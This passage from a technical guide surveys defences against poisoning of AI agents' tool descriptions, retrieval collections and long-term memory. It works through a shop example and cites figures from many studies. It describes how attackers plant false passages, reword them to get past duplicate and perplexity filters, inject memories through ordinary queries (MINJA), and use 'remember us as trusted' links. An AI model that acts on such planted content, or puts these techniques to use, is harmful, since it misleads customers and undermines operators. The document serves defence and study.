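An MCP server may change its list of tools at any time, so it can pass review and later offer descriptions that the review did not cover. The server should notify clients that have asked to be told of changes. According to claude-howto, Claude Code then adopts the new list automatically.

Pinning detects any change in the wording of a tool's definition after approval, and the check requires no judgement. When the shop approves a tool, it computes a hash of the definition with a function such as SHA-256, for which there is no known way to find two texts with the same hash. Each time the client connects, it recomputes the hash and withholds any tool whose hash has changed until a person has compared the versions.

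The hash should cover the schema as well as the description, because the notes on each input can also carry instructions. Before hashing, the client should put the definition into a standard form, since a server may send the same fields in a different order, and that harmless change would otherwise trigger an alarm. A separate hash for each tool works better than one for the whole list, because MCP lets a server show different tools to users with different permissions.

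*Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes an index file that a website can publish, with a SHA-256 hash for each skill. Few sites use it yet. The publisher recomputes the hash after every change, so a matching hash shows only that the download is intact. To detect changes made since it approved a skill, the shop has to keep the hash from that day and compare later downloads against it.

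Pinning the text of a tool or skill does not detect changes in its behaviour. A tool can keep its description identical and start storing email addresses the next day, and a skill whose text never changes may fetch instructions from a web page that does. Frequent honest updates are also a problem, because reviewers who have approved forty harmless changes are unlikely to read the next one closely.

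### Rewriting descriptions as neutral statements

VIGIL, which Lin and colleagues published in January 2026, rewrites text instead of accepting or rejecting it. One of its five parts turns tool descriptions and runtime messages into plain statements of function. If a description orders the agent to run another tool first, the rewritten version drops the order and says only what the described tool does. The other parts draw up constraints from the user's request alone, propose several sequences of actions, check each against the constraints and the request, and store those that pass.

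The researchers compared VIGIL with an undefended agent on SIREN, using two models. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3-max: undefended → VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro: undefended → VIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all 959 attacks | 73.8 → 8.1 | 58.9 → 12.0 |
| Direct commands in descriptions | 88.5 → 16.1 | 64.9 → 23.0 |
| Invented prerequisites in descriptions | 71.2 → 1.1 | 69.6 → 1.6 |
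| Descriptions that oversell a tool | 65.4 → 24.0 | 54.2 → 38.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 79.6 → 74.5 | 65.3 → 40.8 |

Removing the rewriting alone raised attack success on Qwen3-max from 8.1% to 24.2%, while removing the check on proposed actions raised it to 45.1%. Rewriting therefore helps a good deal, but the check on actions helps more. CaMeL, which keeps its planner away from untrusted data, still let through about 45% of the direct commands on both models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to contamination from the tool descriptions, which the planner has to read.

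Rewriting works best on text that gives instructions. Overselling is harder to remove. "Gives the current refund status of any order" is already a neutral statement of function, so the courier's tool would probably keep it. Against overselling, VIGIL did no better than CaMeL, with success rates within about a percentage point on each model. Rewriting can also harm honest text, as truncation can, because it may remove useful instructions such as "only for orders that a clerk has approved". The experiments don't measure this harm separately, but VIGIL as a whole lost more than a third of Gemini's ordinary tasks, which the researchers attribute to a cautious verifier.

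Adaptive attacks might work better than these 959 fixed ones, and a rewriter that is a language model is itself vulnerable to injection. The shop can reduce both risks because it has few tools and their descriptions rarely change. It can rewrite each description once, when it approves the tool, and have a clerk compare the result with the original and restore any missing restrictions. The agent then reads only the approved version, and the shop repeats the rewrite and comparison if the pin shows that the original has changed.

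## Duplicate and perplexity filters on retrieval collections

The shop can approve a tool description once and pin it, but it cannot do that for a collection of texts that grows every day. Many companies have their models answer questions from such a collection of help pages, manuals, old support answers and forum posts, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the retriever computes the question's embedding and adds the passages with the closest embeddings (often five) to the model's prompt.

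Anyone who can add to the collection can therefore influence the answers. Suppose the shop's collection includes its policy pages and customer forum, and the policy allows refunds for thirty days. A few forum posts claiming ninety days could lead the model to promise ninety. Researchers call this retrieval poisoning. Like forged fields in a tool result, the posts contain no command for a detector to find.

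### Why one false passage is seldom enough

A planted passage has to be close enough to the question for the retriever to pick it, and it then competes with any legitimate passages retrieved alongside it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this competition by giving Google's PaLM 2 five passages per question and varying how many were planted. The model returned the attacker's answer 48% of the time with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five.

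An attacker therefore wants most of the five places. Passages that make the same claim and match the same question tend to resemble each other, and a uniqueness check is meant to detect that resemblance.

### From exact copies to paraphrases

The simplest uniqueness check computes a hash of each passage, for example with SHA-256, and drops any passage whose hash is already in the collection. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes this as common practice when companies load documents. One extra space changes the hash, so an exact copy with different spacing gets through. Canonicalising the text first (lower case, single spaces, no punctuation, cleaned Unicode) lets the check catch copies that differ only in these ways, but it still misses a copy with a single changed word.

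To catch changed words, a program can break each text into overlapping three-word sequences and count how many the two texts share. Take these two sentences:

- The shop gives full refunds for ninety days after delivery.
- The shop offers full refunds for ninety days after delivery.

Each has ten words and so eight sequences, from "the shop gives" to "days after delivery". The changed word appears in three of them, which leaves five in common. Together the sentences contain 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different sequences. The Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of items they share divided by the number in either:

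$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

Changing one word lowers the similarity by more than half because the sentences are so short. Two 200-word passages that differ by one word in the middle share 195 of their 201 distinct three-word sequences, for a similarity of 0.97.

Comparing every pair in a million passages would take about 500 billion comparisons, so filters for large collections estimate similarity with a method called MinHash. The program hashes every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Each of the 11 sequences above is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two sentences get the same minimum exactly when that sequence is one of the 5 they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/11, the Jaccard similarity. The fraction of matches across 200 different hash functions is usually within a few percentage points of that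 similarity. The program stores only the 200 minimums for each text, and it can sort texts by groups of those numbers to find likely pairs without comparing every pair.

A third sentence, "You have three months from the day your parcel arrives to get all your money back," makes nearly the same claim as the other two but shares no three-word sequence with either, so its similarity to both is 0. The usual remedy is to compare embeddings, which the retriever already has and which are meant to reflect meaning. A program can flag two passages when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold (1 means that they point the same way).

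Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared the two approaches. They built groups of six planted passages per question, in one version nearly identical and in another reworded by a language model. A filter based on shared single words flagged every near-identical group and none of the reworded ones. Embeddings did better, at a price:

| Similarity needed for a flag | Near-identical groups flagged | Reworded groups flagged | Honest pairs on one topic wrongly flagged |
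|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row is less usable than its 1.8% false-positive rate suggests, because that rate applies to each pair of passages. Ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs, so if the shop's passages resemble the ones in this test, the filter would wrongly flag about 0.8 pairs per question.

Rewording also makes the attack work better. When Lee and Kim put six planted passages among ten and asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, reworded passages produced the attacker's answer 22.8% of the time and near-identical ones 4.0%. The near-identical passages still did harm, since the model mostly declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. Reliable uniqueness checks therefore catch the version of the attack that is less likely to produce the attacker's answer.

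### Perplexity

A perplexity filter looks at one passage at a time and ignores repetition. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For each token $x_i$, the model gives a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it, and

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high.

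The perplexity filter became popular in 2023 because of an attack in which a program searched for strings that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. The strings it found were gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set a threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of ordinarily worded harmful requests, and almost none of the machine-made strings passed. They also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time, because a short string may barely raise the average over a long text. Suppose normal text has a log-perplexity of 3 and gibberish has 8. Twenty tokens of gibberish in a 500-token text raise the average only to 3.2, but a ten-token window inside the gibberish still scores 8.

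Both filters also flagged harmless prompts, on average about 6% for the whole-text filter and about 9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues thought that rejecting one request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead. Attackers could also adapt to the filter. In a test reported in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), strings optimised with the filter in mind had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

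The larger problem is that perplexity depends on how a text is written. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237, both fairly low although the sentences mean opposite things. The typo in "This film is goodd" raises the perplexity to about 1,045. A perplexity filter on the shop's forum would therefore pass a well-written lie and flag customers who type badly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google saw the same pattern with email, where a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly on attacks that people could read.

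Retrieval poisoning uses readable text. A false passage misleads the model by reading like a source, and attackers can have a language model write it, so another language model will almost certainly assign it low perplexity.

### The tests in PoisonedRAG and after

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions in each of three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Without a defence, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time. They then tried the obvious defences:

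- Removing exact duplicates by SHA-256 changed none of these figures, because GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately and no two were the same.
- No perplexity threshold separated the planted passages from the rest. Any setting that caught most of them also flagged a large share of honest texts.
- Paraphrasing the customer's question before the search, so that passages written to match the original wording might miss, lowered success to 87%, 93% and 79%.
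- Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 left planted text as only a tenth of what the model read, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one collection.

The models in these tests are old, and the attack now looks somewhat weaker. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks, which lost much of their effect on expanded versions of the usual datasets. In an October 2026 retest, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, used the passages Zou and colleagues had released. When ten passages were retrieved and five of them were planted, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 23% to 40% of questions, depending on the collection, and Meta's older Llama-2-13B did so for 77% to 87%. Even GPT-4o's rate is far too high for a shop that has to honour what its assistant promises.

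Perplexity is now used mainly as one signal among several. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) combines it with text similarity. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that lightweight filters were insufficient on their own and that combining checks on retrieval with checks on the model's answer worked best.

### Keeping the majority or throwing it out

Newer defences look at the retrieved passages as a group, and they disagree about what agreement means.

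RobustRAG prompts the model to answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. ReliabilityRAG identifies which passages contradict each other and keeps a large consistent set. Both treat agreement as a sign of reliability and come with guarantees that hold as long as the number of planted passages stays below some limit.

GuardRAG treats close agreement among retrieved passages as suspicious. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops any whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more with that of a higher-ranked passage. It then finds the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets a threshold at the middle of the largest gap between consecutive values. Passages closer together than the threshold form clusters. GuardRAG scores each cluster of three or more passages by relevance, size and compactness, removes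 the highest-scoring cluster, and gives the model the remaining passages.

The table shows the share of questions in the HotpotQA dataset that the model answered as the attacker wanted. Each defence received the same ten passages.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
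| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

ReliabilityRAG helps a good deal while the planted passages are a minority. When they make up half of the ten passages, GPT-4o does worse with it than with no defence, probably because the planted passages are then the largest group that agree with each other. GuardRAG works well in both cases, though its designers ran these tests themselves. When they simulated an attacker who knew the defence and spread the planted passages out, the attack success rate on the model they tested rose to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

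Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found much the same with three planted passages and five places for retrieved passages. The attacker controls a tiny part of the collection, but the retriever selects passages that match the question, and the planted ones match it well. All three, a majority of the five, reached the model in 53% of cases. When at least one planted passage reached the model, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG let the attack succeed 51.2% of the time, against 57.6% with no defence. They also cut the share of correct answers on clean collections from 32.8% to 21.6%. Li and colleagues question whether the conditions for the two methods' guarantees hold after retrieval, not the guarantees themselves.

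The CoordGuard filter removes the group of passages most similar to each other and to the question. It cut attack success to 16.7%, but correct answers on clean collections fell to 19.2% because it removed passages for about 90% of harmless questions. A milder version removes passages only when their scores are unusually high, using a threshold set on harmless questions. With this version, correct answers stayed at 31.5%, but 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

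GuardRAG and CoordGuard do little against a single planted passage because it has nothing to cluster with. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work better in that case. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on those two succeeded 22.8% of the time when one planted passage reached the model and 59.1% when three did. A single passage can still be dangerous. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports attacks that need only one per question and outperform earlier attacks.

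### Agreement counts only between independent sources

Agreement among passages is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five passages each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. At least three of them are wrong about 5.8% of the time, and they would seldom contain the same error. Now suppose that three of the five copied their claim from one source, which also has a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single passage, and it is always wrong if one attacker wrote all three.

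Uniqueness checks don't help tell these situations apart, because they compare wording. One person with a language model can write five passages that pass every check above. Independent reports can also have identical text. If two customers each write "strap broke after two days", a shop that deletes duplicates before counting complaints loses one of them. GuardRAG and CoordGuard measure closeness more cleverly, but they also use only the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that honest passages about the same fact can form the same kind of group.

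Adding more judges doesn't make their errors independent if they all read the same passages. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) proposes giving several agents identical documents and taking a majority vote, on the theory that the majority will probably be right even if one or two agents are misled. This may well reduce random reading mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes in the documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system whose voters were three models from different companies, trained on different data, and their errors still weren't independent when they read the same retrieved text. The same doubt applies to consensus-based defences for agents' memories, such as A-MemGuard and SAGE-Mem.

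Evidence that passages are independent has to come from their provenance rather than their text. The shop's simplest option is to answer questions about refund periods from its policy pages alone, so that forum posts can't change the answer, however many there are. For questions that only customers can answer, such as whether a shoe runs small, it can use at most one passage per account and only from accounts with a confirmed order. An attacker can still open five accounts and buy five pairs of shoes, but each extra passage now costs money. Establishing independence is much harder on the open web, where ten news sites may have rewritten one press release and one person can cheaply register ten domains.

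### Repetition that belongs in the collection

Honest text often repeats. A shop prints the same returns notice on 400 product pages, manuals share safety warnings, and customers quote earlier emails in their replies. Removing copies from the retrieved passages does little harm and can make room for something more useful. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on clean collections, adding near-identical copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, although the filter then removed more than a quarter of the honest text. When honest passages paraphrased one another, they passed the duplicate check but formed tight clusters. The cluster filter removed more than a third of them, and accuracy fell to 72%. That filter is therefore most likely to delete well-documented facts, which many sources explain in their own words.

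Deleting copies when text is stored is riskier than hiding them when it is retrieved. If the shop keeps only the copy of the notice from one product's page, a search limited to another product finds no notice, and removing the first product from sale deletes the only copy. Storing the text once, with a list of every page it appears on, saves the same space and avoids both problems.

A forum reply that quotes the ninety-day claim to correct it closely resembles the false post, so a filter may drop the correction and keep the error. A 200-word policy page with "thirty" changed to "ninety" has a similarity of 0.97 to the original, and most near-duplicate filters would treat the two as copies. A filter that keeps whichever copy ranks higher for the question, as GuardRAG does, could then discard the real policy. The shop can avoid this by always keeping the copy from its own pages and sending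 a clerk any pair of near-copies that differ in a number.

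## What an agent may write to its memory

The shop decides which pages go into its help collection, but its agent may also build a collection of its own. Many agents now have long-term memory, a store of notes that lasts from one session (a single conversation or task) to the next. Customers cannot write to this store directly, but they supply much of the text that the agent summarizes there.

### How a note outlives its session

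During or after a session, a model writes notes on whatever seems worth keeping, such as "customer 4417 prefers email to phone", and a program stores them. In later sessions, a retriever finds the notes closest to the new question, much as it finds help pages, and adds them to the prompt. Some systems also periodically have a model merge old notes into shorter ones, which engineers call consolidation.

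Some agents store worked examples instead of facts. They keep each question with the reasoning they used to answer it, and imitate that reasoning when a similar question comes in. Several defences work on only one of these two kinds of memory.

Suppose a planted sentence in an email leads the shop's agent to note that refunds no longer need a clerk's approval. Without memory, the sentence could affect only the reply to that email, but a stored note comes back whenever a question resembles it. If 2% of the shop's 500 daily emails retrieve the note and nobody notices for six weeks, it will be in the prompt for 420 replies, nearly all to people who never dealt with the attacker. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, describes an injection in February that does its damage in April, with nothing suspicious in the logs at either point.

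*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the error can also reinforce itself. An agent that stores worked examples will store its wrong answer as another example, which makes the next wrong answer more likely.

Storing and retrieving more notes makes agents better at long tasks, but it also gives attackers more opportunities, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). The easiest protection is therefore to store less.

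### Records planted by ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant records in an agent's memory without access to the memory store. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that store worked examples. In one test, the attacker wanted a hospital's agent to look up patient B whenever anyone asked about patient A. The attacker asked normal questions about patient A and added a false remark linking the two patients. The agent repeated the link in its reasoning and stored the result, then retrieved it when later users asked about patient A.

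The attack was tested on a hospital agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a record with the false reasoning. When other users then asked about the target, the agent followed that reasoning 76.8% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital data to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

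These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that all users share one memory. The second is that the agent stores nearly everything or, in the shopping agent's case, whatever satisfied its user, who here is the attacker. The third is that the memory starts out empty or almost empty. Dong and colleagues tested the third assumption by varying the number of harmless questions from other users. Raising that number from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital data, but success stayed above 80% on the other set and for the shopping agent.

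Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger effect. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on a hospital agent running GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded 6.67% of the time. Retrieving ten records per question instead of three raised the rate to 38%. They conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records, but they tested only one pair of patients. A large store also helps only if it contains records about the right person, and a newly admitted patient or a new customer of the shop has very few.

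The shop can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate memory, so that an attacker has to take over a customer's account to reach that customer's notes. Separate memories do not help when the customer's own agent reads a hostile web page. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents without defences, planted memories steered 55% to 67% of responses toward the attacker's target. Entries that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than entries from user messages.

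### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) documented a commercial version of this attack in February. Most major AI assistants let a web link open a new chat with a request already filled in. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and used the request to tell the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

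Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One sold security products, and several may have used the same free tools for making these buttons.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. Even so, the method would get past the sensible rule that an assistant should store only what its user asks it to store, because the request arrives as the user's own message.

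A confirmation step would catch many of these, since a user who expected a summary would see a question about trusting a company. Schneider recommends that the assistant store nothing until the user approves. He observes that Google's Gemini shows a message when it saves a memory, but people rarely notice it.

Microsoft also advises security teams to search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This keyword rule probably works well because it has a narrow target, like the Wikimedia Commons rule against page-renaming vandalism. Few legitimate links contain a request to remember something. In ordinary chats, the same words usually come from users who want the assistant to remember something.

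### Checks before storage

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, part of its guidance on agents, lists four ways into memory: user messages, tool results, messages from other agents, and consolidation. It warns that companies often check only the first. Each needs the same three layers of checks:

- A schema sets the type and maximum length of each field and rejects entries that lack a required one. For the shop, this could mean a customer number, a category from a fixed list, and a note of at most 200 characters.
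- A guardrail looks for injection attempts and forbidden topics.
- A contextual check asks whether the entry fits the current task. A note about supplier payments that comes out of a conversation about a late parcel would fail.

AWS recommends blocking clearly harmful entries and sending doubtful ones to a quarantine queue, where a person reviews them. The queue should record the agent, session, time and source of each entry, so that the reviewer can investigate. AWS also advises running the guardrail twice, once before the raw events enter storage and again before consolidation.

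OWASP offers a free program, Agent Memory Guard, that it says screens every memory read and write, then allows the entry, removes the sensitive part, quarantines it or blocks it. Its detectors look for typical injection phrases, passwords and personal data, unusual size, and rapid changes to one entry. It also compares entries that should not change with stored SHA-256 hashes, which reveals changes made directly in the database, which write-time checks would miss.

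The strongest of these rules prevents ordinary writes from changing protected fields. If the shop's refund limit is a protected field, a note that would raise it fails however it is worded. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, says in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) that knowing this rule doesn't help an attacker, because it depends on the field and not on the wording.

In the project's own benchmark, the program caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless entries, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the misses were access keys slightly longer than the pattern allowed, and the third was a block of data just under the size limit. Fifteen harmless entries are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a program that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless entries would still flag none of the 15 about one time in twenty. Gudur's team chose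 the attacks by hand and has not yet run its planned tests with adaptive attacks.

### "Always reply in metric"

A rule against storing commands would block many planted memories, but it would also block legitimate ones, such as "always reply in metric" or Microsoft's example, "always respond formally". Wei and colleagues give a harmful example with the same grammar, "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which would steer an agent toward phishing emails but would sound reasonable to most reviewers.

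The rule also misses false statements, as any search for commands does. "Customer 4417 has confirmed her new bank account" would pass.

A language model can judge more than grammar, but it also has trouble detecting these attacks. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o two prompts for detecting their attack. The specific prompt described the trick they used on the hospital agent, and the general prompt asked the model to flag anything that might be risky.

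| Agent | Attacks flagged, specific prompt | Attacks flagged, general prompt | Harmless questions flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, first dataset | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Hospital, second dataset | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt caught nearly all attacks on the agent it described and none on the other agents. The general prompt missed most attacks on the shopping and exam agents, and on one hospital dataset it flagged two thirds of the harmless questions. Newer models would probably do better, but their judgment of whether a preference really belongs to the user would still be a guess.

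The shop can avoid much of this guesswork with typed fields. *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* (Chalef, 2026), written for Zep, a company that sells memory storage for agents, suggests replacing a general "remember this text" tool with one that records a particular preference for a particular person, along with the message it came from. "Always reply in metric" then becomes the value "metric" in a units field, which only affects units. "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" has no field, so it is not stored. The drawback is that the agent also forgets anything else the shop did not anticipate, such as a customer's remark that her doorbell is broken.

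### Comparing what several memories lead to

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues designed, makes no attempt to judge a memory on its own. They cite a benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries, mostly because the entries looked harmless in isolation. Their program waits until a question arrives and checks where each memory would lead the agent:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the question, normally four.
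2. For each memory separately, a model explains how it would use that memory to answer. The program reduces each explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. The program compares the chains and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others.
4. It saves the rejected chain in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the program compares its plan with these lessons and has the agent revise the plan if one is similar.

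In the phishing example, one memory would lead the agent to favour the urgent-looking email and the other three would not, so the program drops that memory.

*A-MemGuard*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports in its abstract that its defence cut attack success by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of one test, in which the attacker could write poisoned records directly into a hospital agent's memory. The defence did less well on end-to-end results, which count whether the attack affected the final outcome. The table gives each figure without the defence, then with it. DPR and REALM are the two retrievers tested, and correct answers refer to questions with no attack.

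| Model and retriever | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success end to end | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

On a question-answering agent, end-to-end attack success fell by only 5 to 19 percentage points. For a MINJA-style attack, it fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. A perplexity filter did not reduce that attack's success with GPT-4o-mini, so this is a real improvement, but about one attack in four still worked.

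On the hospital agent with Llama and DPR, the attack's end-to-end success rate fell from 42.1% to 4.3% when the program compared eight memories instead of two. Sunil and colleagues found that, without such a defence, retrieving more records helped the attacker. Retrieving more memories brings in more poisoned ones, but it also gives the program more clean ones to compare them with.

The method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are honest, but, as with the passages discussed earlier, they may agree because one person wrote them all. It also needs reasoning to compare. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that it therefore cannot protect agents that store facts, such as "prefers email to phone", with no chain of reasoning. The shop's customer notes are facts of this kind.

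### Evidence and belief

*Before It Persists*, also from ICML 2026, describes SAGE-Mem, which defends stored facts at write time. It first stores an observation as evidence, and promotes it to a belief, which the agent may rely on, only when it has enough independent support and nothing contradicts it.

In the shop, an email announcing a customer's new address would count as evidence. If the customer also changed the address while logged in to her account, the program could promote the new address. Five emails from the same sender would still count as one piece of evidence.

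In tests on long conversations that include images, SAGE-Mem with a strict setting let no poisoned entries into the agent's beliefs. However, the agent completed only 46.0% of its ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 64.2% for a defence that acts when the agent retrieves memories. Some of that loss may be unavoidable with this design, because many true facts have only one source. For example, only the customer can confirm that she prefers metric units. The shop could exempt harmless preferences from the rule and apply it to facts that affect money or addresses.

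A version of the rule for web-browsing agents did better on one kind of attack, blocking all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer. The agent's task score barely changed (15.5% under attack, 16.0% without), although it was already too low to fall much. Across five kinds of attack, the share that got into memory fell from 25.5% to 3.7%. The share that affected retrieval fell by a much smaller proportion, from 56.4% to 36.9%.

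### A limit on false alarms

Most of these defences come with a false-positive rate measured on a test set, but no assurance about the next user. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at an ICML workshop, provides a limit on false positives that the operator can calculate in advance. It checks memories in batches, each made up of the entries the agent retrieved for one question.

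It starts with the entries' metadata and ignores the text. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves four notes. One customer account wrote three of them within a few minutes, in the same session, and the fourth came from the policy page weeks earlier. Three of the six pairs of notes are close together in time, which gives a score of 3/6 = 0.5. The four notes have two distinct writers, so the score for repeated writers is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four notes share a session, which gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75. The system combines the three scores and flags the batch if the result is unusually high compared with clean batches.

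If the batch passes, a language model judges each entry and gives the probability that it is malicious. The system keeps the highest of these probabilities and flags the batch if it exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs the same judge on $N$ clean batches. A new clean batch is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking of scores, provided it comes from the same kind of traffic. The operator therefore knows the chance that it ranks above the threshold without knowing anything about the judge:

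$$\Pr(\text{judge flags a clean batch}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the operator's target error rate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is about 8.2% for 30 clean batches and would be about 5.3% for 300.

The measured false-positive rate averaged 9.6% over 48 test settings, above the theorem's 8.2% limit. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, so the two together could flag up to about 13%. Deshmukh and colleagues also warn that the limit holds on average and not in every setting, and the rate exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 settings.

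A limit on false alarms also does not guarantee that the check catches anything. One judge model gave nearly every entry a probability close to 1, so its threshold rose to 1 and it never flagged a batch. Across all settings, the judge's semantic check alone caught 38% of attacks, while the metadata check, a syntactic check on who wrote what and when, caught 99% alone.

The check's success depends on the conditions of the tests, where at least two of the retrieved entries were poisoned and came from a coordinated burst. Recall fell to 73% when only two entries were poisoned, and to 47% against an adaptive attacker who disguised all three kinds of metadata. The system does not cover attacks that plant a single note. The check would also suit a shared memory better than a separate one for each customer, because a customer would write nearly everything in their own memory, often in one session,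 and honest notes would look coordinated.

### Write time or read time

When the defences above act affects how much computation they need. Suppose the shop's agent writes 300 notes a day and answers 500 questions, with four retrieved notes per question. Judging each note once, at write time, takes 300 model judgements a day, while judging every retrieved note takes 2,000. MemShield's metadata check cut the number of judgements by 67.8% in its tests, which would leave about 640. A-MemGuard would need at least 2,000 explanations. Extraction often runs in the background, where a slow check delays nobody, but a read-time check delays the customer's answer.

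The shop could save money by storing and reusing each verdict, but a stored verdict cannot take a new question into account. Sunil and colleagues tested a system with this problem, in which a language model helped to give each new entry a trust score and a read-time filter later dropped entries with low scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that it scored, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151, each with the maximum score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. A filter set to drop scores below 0.5 would have removed none of them. To help, the filter would have needed information that the first check lacked.

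A check that runs when the agent writes a note to memory can use the original email and its sender. That information may be gone by the time the agent reads the note, unless the program stored it with the note. A check at read time can use the question, the other retrieved notes and the action the agent is about to take.

When an agent reads from its memory, Chalef advises filtering notes by source before ranking them by similarity. If a customer has filled the store with ten notes that match a question better than the official one does, a program that picks the top four and then removes customer notes ends up with none, though it would have found the official note by filtering first.

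Mistakes are harder to undo when writing to memory than when reading from it. A read-time check runs again at the next question, but a stored note may influence other notes. Agent Memory Guard can restore an earlier copy of the whole memory, but if an attacker planted a note on 3 March and the shop finds it on 14 April, restoring the copy from 2 March also deletes six weeks of legitimate notes.

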